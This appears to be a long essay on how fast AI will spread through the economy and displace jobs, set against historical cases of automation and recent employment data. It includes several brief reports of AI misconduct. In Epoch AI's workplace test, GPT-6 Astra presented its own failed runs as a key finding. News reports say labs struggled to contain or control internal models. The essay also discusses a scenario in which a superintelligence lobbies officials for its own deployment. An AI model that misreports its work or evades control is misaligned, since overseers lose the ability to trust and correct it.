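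National totals showed almost none of this. There were about 140,000 operators in 1920 and 194,000 in 1940, counting those at telephone companies and those at the private switchboards of hotels, hospitals and other businesses. The occupation grew while AT&T was automating most of its network, because people were making many more calls and more organisations had their own switchboards. But the share of telephone companies' operator jobs held by young, white, American-born women fell from 69% in 1920 to 28% in 1940.

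### Tractors and horses

Horses did lose nearly all their work, but the tractor took from about 1910 to 1960 to spread across American farms. Manuelli and Seshadri argue in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* that farmers were mostly right to wait. Economists have often blamed the slow start on obstacles such as a lack of credit or information. The paper's model has no such obstacles, and farmers in it use whichever method is more profitable, yet it still produces a slow spread that matches the historical one.

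Part of the reason is that early tractors were much poorer substitutes for horses than later ones. Manuelli and Seshadri give more weight to wages. Farming with horses takes more human labour, so it remained competitive as long as labour was cheap. Suppose a team of horses needs 200 more hours of human work a year than a tractor, but the tractor costs $80 a year more to own and run. At 30 cents an hour, the extra labour costs $60, so the horses are cheaper. At 60 cents, it costs $120, so the tractor is cheaper, even though the tractor hasn't changed. An earlier version of *Frictionless technology diffusion* also includes the prices of horses and mules, which matter because a tractor is less worth buying when horses are cheaper.

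A model without obstacles can fit the history even if some farmers did face them. But the fit shows that slow adoption alone isn't evidence that buyers are slow or stubborn, because a new machine may not be worth its price yet.

Early tractors were also limited in what they could do. Gross finds in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* that they spread quickly in the narrow uses they suited and hardly at all elsewhere until manufacturers made them more versatile. Almost all the tractors built between 1917 and 1928 had wheels a fixed distance apart. They could pull a plough, but they were poorly suited to weeding between rows of growing maize or cotton. A farmer who bought one for ploughing still needed horses for the rest of the season and had to feed them all year. General-purpose tractors removed the need to keep horses as well.

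The Department of Agriculture counted about 25 million horses and mules on American farms in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. The telephone operators could move into office work, but farmers kept horses mainly for their pulling power. Once machines supplied that power more cheaply for all field work, few farmers had any reason to keep horses.

### Cash machines and bank tellers

The bank teller is the favourite example of people who expect automation to create jobs. Chemical Bank installed an early American cash machine on Long Island in 1969, and there were nearly 500,000 machines by 2020, according to Creators' *What Bank ATMs Teach Us About AI*. Many people expected tellers to disappear. Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, argued that new technology was moving workers into other jobs rather than replacing them entirely. In his data, the number of tellers held steady and even rose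 slightly as the machines arrived, as Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) notes.

According to an explanation quoted in Acton Institute's *ATMs, bank tellers, and the automation paradox*, cash machines reduced the number of tellers an average city branch needed from about 21 to about 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, helped by deregulation. At 13 tellers per branch instead of 21, a bank needs about 60% more branches to employ as many tellers as before. Growth on that scale is possible, but cash machines don't guarantee it.

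The tellers' job changed too. As the machine took over routine cash handling, they spent more time getting to know customers, which, as Bessen points out, helped the bank sell those customers profitable services.

The number of US tellers later fell from well over 500,000 in 2010 to about 350,000 in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Cash machines had been common for decades by then, so they are unlikely to be the main cause. Online and mobile banking fit the timing better. Cash machines make branches cheaper to run, but banking apps give customers less reason to visit a branch, and banks have closed many branches since 2010. Bessen's account of the earlier period can be correct and still be a poor forecast, because it depended on customers continuing to want branches.

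### Are delays getting shorter?

Four cases from one country can't show how typical these delays are. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It estimated that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average, though the delay varied widely across countries and technologies. Countries adopted newer technologies sooner after their invention.

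A technology can arrive in a country long before most people there use it. A country's first telephone counts as an arrival even if hardly anyone else has one for decades. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2018) found that the gap between when technologies first reach rich and poor countries has narrowed, but the gap in how intensively those countries use them after they arrive has widened.

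Software that people can reach over the internet becomes available almost immediately. The shorter lags in Comin and Hobijn's data are therefore a reason to expect AI to become available everywhere quickly, as it largely has already, but they are much weaker evidence that employers will soon rely on it for most of their work. The gap in how intensively countries use a technology matters more for jobs, and by that measure poor countries have been doing worse.

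### What set the pace, and would it apply to a superintelligence?

| Machine | Period | What slowed replacement | What the earlier workers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motor | 1883 to the late 1920s | Redesigning factories; old plants that still worked; power supply | Factory workers kept running the machines |
| Telephone switch | 1889 to 1978 | Poor early switches; linked equipment; small exchanges | Long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies |
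| Tractor | About 1910 to 1960 | Limited early designs; cheap farm labour | Almost nothing, in the case of horses |
| Cash machine | 1969 onwards | Cheaper branches, so banks opened more | Selling and customer service, in fewer jobs since 2010 |

Wages mattered a great deal for tractors and probably for factories, but they don't explain every case. Feigenbaum and Gross found that AT&T was no quicker to automate in cities where more young women already had jobs, even though operators should have been hardest to hire there. Poor early quality delayed both the automatic telephone switch and the tractor, and the need to change other things at the same time delayed the switch and the electric motor.

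These cases also make slow change look more universal than it is, because economists tend to study a technology's spread when it seems puzzlingly slow. Feigenbaum and Gross mention some technologies that spread fast. Farmers took up hybrid seed corn quickly where it suited local conditions, because they could plant it without changing much else about how they farmed. Vaccines and antibiotics spread rapidly in the mid-twentieth century for a similar reason. In these examples, the speed of adoption depends more on how much else has to change than on how powerful the invention is.

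A superintelligent AI would differ from all four machines in two ways. First, engineers spent decades working out how to redesign factories around electric motors, whereas a superintelligence could draw up the new layout, write the training material and plan the conversion itself. Second, it could learn the tasks that earlier machines left to people. Operators kept the enquiries because a switch couldn't answer questions, and tellers moved into sales because a cash machine couldn't sell. Workers couldn't rely on either kind of work if the machine could do it too, although customers might still prefer a person.

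Other causes of delay don't depend on anyone's intelligence. A factory owner with a serviceable steam plant was right to keep it, and better advice wouldn't have changed that. AT&T would still have needed new telephones in millions of homes and approval from regulators. If people who lost their jobs to AI became willing to work for less, a superintelligence would take longer to become cheaper than human workers, just as tractors did when farm wages were low.

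How far these delays apply depends on the job. Electrification is a fair comparison for factory work, where AI would need new machinery, but less so for sales by phone and email, where employers have no old machinery to replace. If an AI could take a worker's place without the employer changing anything else, hybrid corn would be a better comparison than the telephone exchange. Whether even a very capable AI could do this is disputed, because firms would still have to decide what it may see, what it may promise and who is responsible for its mistakes.

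The horse is the most worrying precedent for the eventual outcome. In 1920, after about a decade of tractors, American farms still had some 25 million horses and mules. Farms kept them only as long as tractors were too limited or too expensive for part of the work, and by 1960 nearly nine in ten were gone.

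## Would a far more capable AI still spread slowly?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think a far more capable AI would still spread slowly. They expect AI to change the economy as deeply as electricity did and about as slowly, over decades, even if AI research speeds up without limit. They first made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Dwarkesh Patel thinks slow uptake mostly shows that AI can't yet do the work. Dario Amodei's position is between these views.

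### Four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new ability to an economic effect into four stages. Narayanan applies them to software in *What will be left for us to work on?*

| Stage | Example in software | What slows it |
|---|---|---|
| Methods: models gain abilities | Large language models | Computing power; researchers crowding into popular ideas |
| Products: developers make the abilities usable | Coding agents | Unreliability; links to existing systems; knowledge nobody wrote down |
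| Early adoption: people and firms start using the products | Programmers learning what to hand over | Learning time; old habits; privacy; liability |
| Adaptation: organisations, professions and laws change | Perhaps separate software for every team | Reorganisation; regulation; the need for many parties to agree |

A model can pass its developer's tests and still be a bad product. The health-software company Epic built a tool to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and flooded doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the tool could rely on a diagnosis that someone had already made.

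Products for risky work also improve slowly. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to beat any human at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but over more than two decades, because companies couldn't safely put many more cars on the road until the software got better. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay predicts that developers will have to repeat this process of gradual rollout and improvement in each industry, and sometimes in each firm. Much of what a firm knows is in its employees' heads, and firms are wary of sharing sensitive data.

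Even a finished product may get little use. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, gave the example of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering. Almost a year after their release, fewer than 1% of users used one on any given day. But use rose sharply once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. This weakens the example, because one product release largely fixed what had looked like a slow human habit.

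Narayanan expects adaptation to AI to take decades, and he thinks it has barely begun even in software. If coding agents become good enough, companies might make their own software instead of buying it, and many software firms would no longer be needed. Changes like this require many people and institutions to coordinate, which can take a very long time. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

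"Decades" is an extrapolation from earlier technologies, mainly the electrification of factories. It wasn't calculated by adding up measured delays for AI.

### What the forecast depends on

Like the Navier–Stokes proof, two other AI results went against Narayanan's July 2026 claim that AI lacked great creative insight, by which he meant finding surprising connections between seemingly unrelated fields. In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* described a counterexample, found by AI, that applied algebraic number theory to a problem specialists in that field had no reason to look at. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reported that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said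 the proof introduces a completely new construction.

Narayanan may still be right about work that is harder to check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that expert reviewers rejected the papers leading AI agents wrote when asked to do open-ended AI research.

His argument about diffusion doesn't depend on who is right about creativity because, for example, a hospital's liability rules stay the same when a computer proves a theorem. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a breakthrough tomorrow nor a disappointing model should change how much anyone believes their thesis. This is consistent, but it means that only evidence about how AI is used can count against them for now. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

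The forecast depends far more on whether a laboratory could build an AI that works like a capable new colleague from its first day. Narayanan and Kapoor discussed this with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* defines "strong AGI" as AI that learns, adapts and coordinates at least as well as the best people, while working faster and more cheaply. Both teams agree that such an AI would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed it within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this will happen, because they think an AI can gain those abilities only through a long period of feedback from real work.

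So Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow change is mostly about AI that still has gaps in its abilities. Superintelligence as Bostrom defines it would have few gaps in cognitive work. If it came straight out of a laboratory, Narayanan and Kapoor would accept that their framework had failed.

In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team doubts that the feedback has to be slow. They point out that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. On this view, self-driving cars took decades because AI needed far more data than a person does, and better AI might not need so much. This is a good argument that AI could learn to drive quickly, but a weaker one that a company could quickly show its cars are safe. Serious accidents are rare, so a company needs a great many miles to prove that its cars have fewer of them, however quickly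 the software learned.

### "Diffusion is cope"

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, calls slow diffusion "cope", a comforting excuse for AI that can't do the work. He argues that firms hire people all the time, even though good candidates are hard to tell from bad ones, a bad choice is costly, and a new employee may need months to become useful. AI would be easier to adopt, in his view, because it could read all of a firm's messages and shared files in minutes, and a firm that liked one copy could start another. Patel put the world's wage bill at more than $50 trillion when he repeated the argument to Amodei in *We are near the end of the exponential*.

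He also borrows an argument from the AI researcher Steven Byrnes that skilled, enterprising immigrants fit into an economy almost at once, so an AI with the same abilities should too.

Patel thinks AI mainly lacks the ability to learn on the job. He describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares slides in its own way and every job includes many small tasks like this that change from day to day. Training a model for each one would cost more than it saved, whereas a person learns them from experience and a colleague's comments.

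Narayanan describes much the same obstacle, saying that someone has to make unwritten professional knowledge available to the models. Patel's account is more convincing, because new employees pick up such knowledge without anyone writing it down. If an AI could learn the same way, this barrier would last months at most.

Adopting AI is less like hiring a person where the rules treat the two differently, for example by requiring someone who can hold a professional licence, sign off a decision and answer for it in court. Rules can also hold back skilled immigrants. Doctors trained abroad, for example, often have to requalify before they can practise.

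An AI could also fill a place in an existing organisation, as a new employee does, so an employer could replace workers without waiting for the largest gains, which Narayanan says come from redesigning the organisation. Swapping a steam engine for an electric motor saved little, but wages are a much larger share of most firms' costs than power was, so replacing workers with AI could be profitable even if the firm changed nothing else. The slow start of electrification is therefore less reassuring about jobs than Narayanan suggests.

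Patel also cites low revenue as evidence that AI lacks the necessary ability. He wrote in December 2025 that firms would spend trillions of dollars a year on AI that could match knowledge workers, and that AI companies were earning roughly a ten-thousandth of that. But if AI were cheap, revenue would understate how much work it did. If AI did work for which people now earn $30 trillion a year, at a hundredth of the price, AI companies would earn $300 billion a year, about 30 times Anthropic's annual rate at the start of 2026. Revenue at that time was therefore too low for a general takeover of jobs, but it can't show whether AI lacked the ability or firms were slow to use it.

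Patel has since become more optimistic about the technology. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he expects superintelligence by 2030 but still thinks it is naive to look at GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all white-collar work.

### "Fast adoption, but not infinitely fast"

Amodei told Patel that diffusion is a real constraint even though AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology. A programmer at a large company could start using Claude Code as easily as one at a start-up, he said, but large companies adopt such tools many months later. Lawyers have to review the product, security and compliance staff have to approve it, and someone has to set it up for everyone. Senior managers have to see why spending $50 million makes sense, then explain to people two levels below them how 3,000 developers will start using the tool.

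After the purchase, a company may also need to change its security permissions or rewrite an old program that runs checks before each software release. Amodei said that Claude can rewrite the program, but that someone has to tell it to do so.

Some companies found Claude Code so productive that they were already taking shortcuts in their usual purchasing process. A superintelligence would give them a stronger reason to take shortcuts, and it could prepare most of the paperwork. But security staff would have more to worry about, because an AI that can do anything an employee can do needs an employee's access. Purchasing and security reviews typically take months, so they can't by themselves explain a delay of decades.

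Amodei's evidence for fast adoption is Anthropic's revenue, which rose from nothing to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. He expected growth to slow somewhat in 2026. He thought even a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning a huge number of AI copies as able as Nobel prizewinners, might multiply revenue by three to five each year, or perhaps by ten.

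These would be extraordinary growth rates for a company that size. Starting from $10 billion, revenue would reach $10 trillion in three years if it grew tenfold each year, and in a little over six years if it tripled each year. Even the slower rate, if it lasts, is hard to reconcile with AI taking decades to spread. But revenue doesn't measure how many workers AI replaces. A company that buys Claude Code for 3,000 developers adds to Anthropic's revenue and may still employ all 3,000.

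Amodei's purchases of computing power show how unsure he is about when revenue will arrive. Data centres take a year or two to build, so early in 2026 he had to decide how much computing power to order for 2027. If revenue kept growing tenfold, it would reach $1 trillion by the end of 2027, and he could commit to spending $1 trillion a year on computing for five years. But if he did that and revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. He therefore plans for hundreds of billions and accepts that he may be unable to meet all the demand. He was confident that the "country of geniuses" would arrive within a few years, but he thought that trillions in revenue might take another year or two, or conceivably five.

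This caution is compatible with Amodei's forecasts, though Patel saw a conflict between them. A sensible buyer refuses a bet, even at good odds, if falling a fifth short would be fatal. The caution could still delay the spread of a superintelligence. If every firm wanted it at once, there would be too few chips to run it until builders finished more data centres.

### What ability can't change

A more capable AI would make fewer mistakes, learn a firm's unwritten habits and cope with its old software, because good employees already do all three. Laws are harder to get past. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on AI legal advice, and resistance to self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune,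 November 2026). California still barred the cars from freeways that month after several drove into a construction closure.

A superintelligent driver would presumably have avoided the closure. But a regulator can't know that in advance and may want to see a track record first, which takes time to build.

Workers can sometimes get around slow institutions by using AI on their own. The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Surveys can differ this much partly because they count different uses. We can't infer much about replacement from either figure, because a doctor who consults a chatbot is still doing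 the job. Removing the doctor would require a decision by the hospital, its insurer and usually a regulator, so an employee couldn't do it quietly.

Narayanan usually cites clinical trials as an example of a limit outside the laboratory. Kapoor and colleagues now say that governments might partly reform trials, for example by accepting more testing by computer simulation. Amodei pointed out that COVID vaccines took a year and a half to reach the public, far less than the 10 to 15 years that Narayanan gives for many treatments. Officials can therefore remove some of the delay when they want to, but a trial of whether a drug still works after five years has to last five years.

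Long trials delay treatments but would do little to protect jobs, since AI could still replace the researchers who run the trials. Trials protect a job more directly when the AI itself is being tested, as when a regulator has to approve software that would diagnose patients without a doctor.

Ownership also limits what a capable AI can do. Hospitals control patient records and companies control their customer lists, and they can refuse to share them. *AI 2027* predicts that a superintelligence would help overcome such resistance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. That is possible, but officials would have to be persuaded, and many would have strong reasons to be wary of a machine arguing for its own deployment.

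### Could companies run by AI go around the slow ones?

If existing companies are too slow to adopt AI, new ones could replace them, as Shulman expects. A company that used AI for every role from the start would have no staff to retrain, no old software to connect and no middle managers to convince. Owners of new factories had a similar advantage in adopting electric motors.

Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede the point in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They write that when a person has to approve every decision an AI makes, either the person tends to approve decisions without properly checking them or the company loses to a less careful competitor. They expect companies to rely instead on audits, live monitoring and automatic cut-offs, and to employ people to run them. A company could use all of these and still have very few employees.

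They also argue that careless companies tend to lose. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and did well. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. This is reasonable evidence about an industry where mistakes kill people and regulators can stop the cars. It is weaker evidence about an AI-run agency that sells office supplies by email, whose mistakes cost money and irritate customers.

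Such an agency would still need people and institutions outside it. Software generally can't own a company or enter a contract, so a person or an existing company would have to own the agency and be responsible for its debts. Banks normally have to identify who owns and controls a business before they open an account for it. An insurer would have no track record to base a price on. In a regulated field such as medicine or financial advice, the agency would also need a licence, and the rules may require a named, qualified person. These requirements might keep a few people employed at each company, but they wouldn't save most of the jobs there.

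The AI workers would also have to coordinate well enough to run a company together, and they might not, even if each did its job better than a person. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are sceptical, denying in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that AGI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy".

Finding customers would probably take longest. An AI-run company doesn't have to reorganise itself, but if it sells to other businesses, their lawyers and security staff still have to review it. If AI-run companies started with 1% of a market and doubled their share every year, they would need nearly seven years to take the whole market. If they tripled their share each year, they would need a little over four. Both periods are far shorter than Narayanan's decades, but they assume that customers are willing to switch and that governments allow it.

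### Models that never leave the laboratory

By late 2026, developers were themselves delaying the spread of their strongest AI. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in tests of whether it behaved as intended (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The delay was short, as OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

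Other delays may be longer. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, and some were discussing whether to keep future models for internal use only.

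Greater ability could make this delay longer, because a more capable model can do more damage if it misbehaves. But unless governments step in, withholding a model works only until a less cautious competitor releases an equally strong one. The developer can also still use the model internally. *AI 2027* points out that AI companies face few of the usual obstacles to adoption, since they are lightly regulated and already know how to use their own systems. A withheld model could therefore take over much of the work of the company's AI researchers while salespeople everywhere else were still competing with older, weaker models.

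## What has AI done to work so far?

Half of American employees were using AI at work by early 2026. In a large sample of payroll records, the occupations most exposed to AI still had slightly more workers than when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The clearest losses are among people in their early twenties, because employers in those occupations now hire fewer of them.

### How much of the work AI does

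In February 2026 the polling company Gallup asked 23,717 employees how often they used AI in their jobs. The share who used it at all had risen from 21% in mid-2023 to 50%, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026). The 50% covers any use over a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (2026). Only 28% used AI at least a few times a week, and 13% used it every day.

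Senior people use AI the most. In late 2025, Gallup found that 44% of leaders used AI frequently, compared with 30% of managers and 23% of employees with no management duties. So adoption is unlikely to be slow mainly because leaders have never tried AI.

Someone who asks a chatbot one question a month counts as a user, so these figures are a poor measure of how much work AI does. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) measures this more directly. The research group surveyed 1,106 employed adults in July about ten common office tasks. Among people who do each task, 57% use AI to design software or computer systems, 46% to analyse data and 25% to keep records. But AI does all or nearly all of the task for only 10% of those who design software or computer systems, and for less than 7% of those who do each of the other tasks.

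One in five workers told Epoch AI that AI now does most or all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. However, those colleagues may have moved on to other work.

In a survey by Epoch AI, workers kept two thirds of what AI produced with minor edits or none, but they left only 6% completely unchanged. When AI did most or all of a task, it saved time in 53% of cases, compared with 37% when it did only part. About one in six AI-assisted tasks took longer than before. Epoch AI counted tasks rather than hours, so the survey doesn't measure the share of the working week that AI has taken over.

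### Can AI do the jobs at Epoch AI?

Epoch AI has also tested whether AI could replace its own employees. In the October 2026 round, six leading models attempted 11 tasks from the organisation's regular work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee gets. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

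In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. They warn that this doesn't put AI 65% of the way to automating the work, since the models may have met the easier requirements. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A mistake like that can make a whole report worthless, even if most of it is good.

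*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models, and again none met the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

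If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in less than a month. No model passed, partly because of how Epoch AI chose the tasks. It had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If the testers drop each task that AI learns to do, the remaining tasks will always be ones it fails.

AI started much lower on freelance projects. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human judges rate an AI's work on a paid project as at least as good as a professional's. When the index came out, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. Human Progress reports that scores have risen rapidly since then and that Claude Fable 5 set a new record.

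### Why 70% accuracy can save a lot of work or very little

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding information on the web, and 26 airline customer service tasks, such as changing a booking. Each agent attempted every task five times under identical conditions. They also reworded the instructions, made software tools fail at random and changed data formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

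Narayanan reports in *What will be left for us to work on?* that accuracy rose sharply over the period, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely at all on general tasks.

One part of the reliability score measures whether an agent gets the same result each time it tries a task. If its chance of succeeding at a task is *p*, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Of Narayanan's two agents with 70% accuracy, the one that always succeeds on the same tasks scores 1, and the one that may fail at any task scores 0.16.

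An employer would quickly notice the difference. Suppose a company gets 100 customer requests a day and an employee takes ten minutes to handle each one, so without AI the staff need 1,000 minutes a day. Checking an AI agent's answer takes five minutes.

| | Agent succeeds on the same 70 requests | Agent succeeds on an unpredictable 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the staff must check | 0 | 100 |
| Requests the staff must handle themselves | 30 | 30 |
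| Staff time | 300 minutes | 800 minutes |

The first agent saves 70% of the staff's time once the company has worked out which requests it can handle. The second agent saves 20%. If a check took more than seven minutes, using the second agent would take more staff time than it saved. Without the checks, 30 customers a day would get a wrong answer.

Unpredictable mistakes matter less when someone reviews the work anyway. Rabanser and colleagues think this is why coding assistants spread widely despite being unreliable. If an agent could tell when it had failed, staff would only need to check the doubtful answers, which would solve much of the problem. Newer models have generally become better at recognizing their failures in customer service, but not on the general tasks. They also break fewer of the airline's rules, but the most common violation is still charging or refunding the wrong amount.

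The small rise in reliability understates how much more useful agents have become. Rabanser and colleagues separate reliability from accuracy, so an agent that fails every time counts as perfectly consistent. If an agent goes from always succeeding on the same 40% of tasks to always succeeding on the same 80%, its consistency doesn't change, but a company can give it twice as much work. The study also covers only two sets of tasks, and the newest models it tested predate GPT-6.

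### Fewer jobs for beginners

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks American employment in unusual detail, using records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed set of firms that together have 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. It ranks occupations by how much of their work language models could do, divides them into five groups, and follows employment from November 2022 to June 2026.

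Total employment at these firms rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so the researchers found no widespread loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% between 2022 and 2026 in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups, up from a 15% gap in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

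Employers hired fewer young workers but didn't let them go more often than before. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with work they still do themselves. This pattern would be expected if AI were replacing beginners, and higher interest rates or remote work don't obviously explain it. The gap also remains after excluding technology firms and computer occupations.

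Young people's employment did about 18 percentage points worse in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. The researchers present this gap as a description, not as proof that AI caused it. When they account for how many workers in each occupation have degrees, the gap falls to 9 points. When they also account for interest rates and remote work, it is 8 points, which could be due to chance.

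A weak job market for graduates could explain much of the gap even if AI had no effect. But AI may be best at replacing the kind of written-down knowledge that universities teach, in which case controlling for education hides part of AI's effect. Exposed occupations were also on a different path during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. AI probably accounts for some of the 19%, but nobody knows yet how much.

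Other researchers have found similar falls in hiring among exposed young workers in the United States and Britain, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. In October 2026, the Banque de France's *Generative AI* also reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in the total number of employees. The American gap is therefore not just a peculiarity of ADP's customers, though the French pattern alone can't separate the effect of AI from that of other changes that have affected office jobs since 2022.

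Some evidence from Canada counts against blaming AI for the fall in youth hiring. Statistics Canada found no broad sign that AI had substantially reduced hiring, as Head Topics reported in November 2026, and youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. A general slowdown in hiring hurts beginners most because they don't yet have a job to keep. AI could still be making the decline worse in exposed jobs.

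In *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, Fortune reported in December 2026 that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers typically lay off or discharge more than 1.5 million people a month. Some of these companies may have been cutting jobs under financial pressure, like the ones Narayanan looked at. But the count also misses vacancies that companies decide not to fill, which is how most of the change seems to be happening.

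AI also creates jobs. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction employment connected with data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. But much of that work will end when the buildings are finished, and a 23-year-old who can't find an office job may not be able or willing to do it.

### Radiologists, translators and software engineers

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at the work within five years. Narayanan says there are more radiologists now than there were then, and that they are adopting AI enthusiastically. He thinks one reason for the growth is that people want more of a service when it becomes faster and cheaper.

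An ageing population needs more scans with or without AI, so AI may have contributed little to the growth. But the case shows that it is risky to predict the end of a job just because AI can do one of its tasks. Besides reading scans, radiologists advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

Translation is harder to explain in this way, since most of a translator's work is producing text. Narayanan says in a talk that machine translation had almost matched people nearly a decade ago. Yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable, and forecasts for the next decade show little change. He attributes this to there being almost no limit to how much people could translate, or into how many languages.

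Translation is the best of the three cases for people who doubt that AI will eliminate jobs quickly, because the software is cheap, widely available and good at the main task, yet the number of translators has stayed stable. But the headcount doesn't capture other possible changes. Translators may earn less per page, or spend their time correcting machine drafts instead of writing their own. People may also do a shrinking share of all translation.

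Software engineering has grown through many earlier gains in productivity. Narayanan says that each of several waves of programming tools made engineers nearly ten times as productive, while their number grew roughly 10,000-fold. He says the data completely contradict the idea that a tenfold gain in productivity means a tenth as many engineers.

That is a good reply to anyone who assumes the amount of software is fixed. It is less reassuring about the future, because AI may also learn the work that earlier tools left to engineers. The total can also hide what is happening to beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list software engineering among the exposed fields. A company can keep its experienced engineers while hiring no new ones. If many companies did this for ten years, they would eventually run short of experienced engineers, unless AI had learned to do their work too.

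### Driverless taxis

Driving is a physical job that AI already does commercially with nobody at the wheel. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and Waymo opened fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By November 2026 its cars were giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. If a human driver gives two rides an hour and works 40 hours a week, it would take about 6,000 drivers to give that many. That is a small number for a country with millions of professional drivers, 17 years after the project began, but nearly all of the growth has come since 2023.

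Waymo found that its driverless cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had over the same distance, more than 270 million miles up to June 2026. The company did the analysis itself, but the difference and the distance are both large. Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. American traffic kills a little more than one person per 100 million miles, so human drivers would cause only about three deaths over that distance.

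Despite this record, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways on November 11. The ban followed the construction closure incident and another in which a car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides across the country, for the second time in 2026, but continued to run on city streets. By the end of the month, it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

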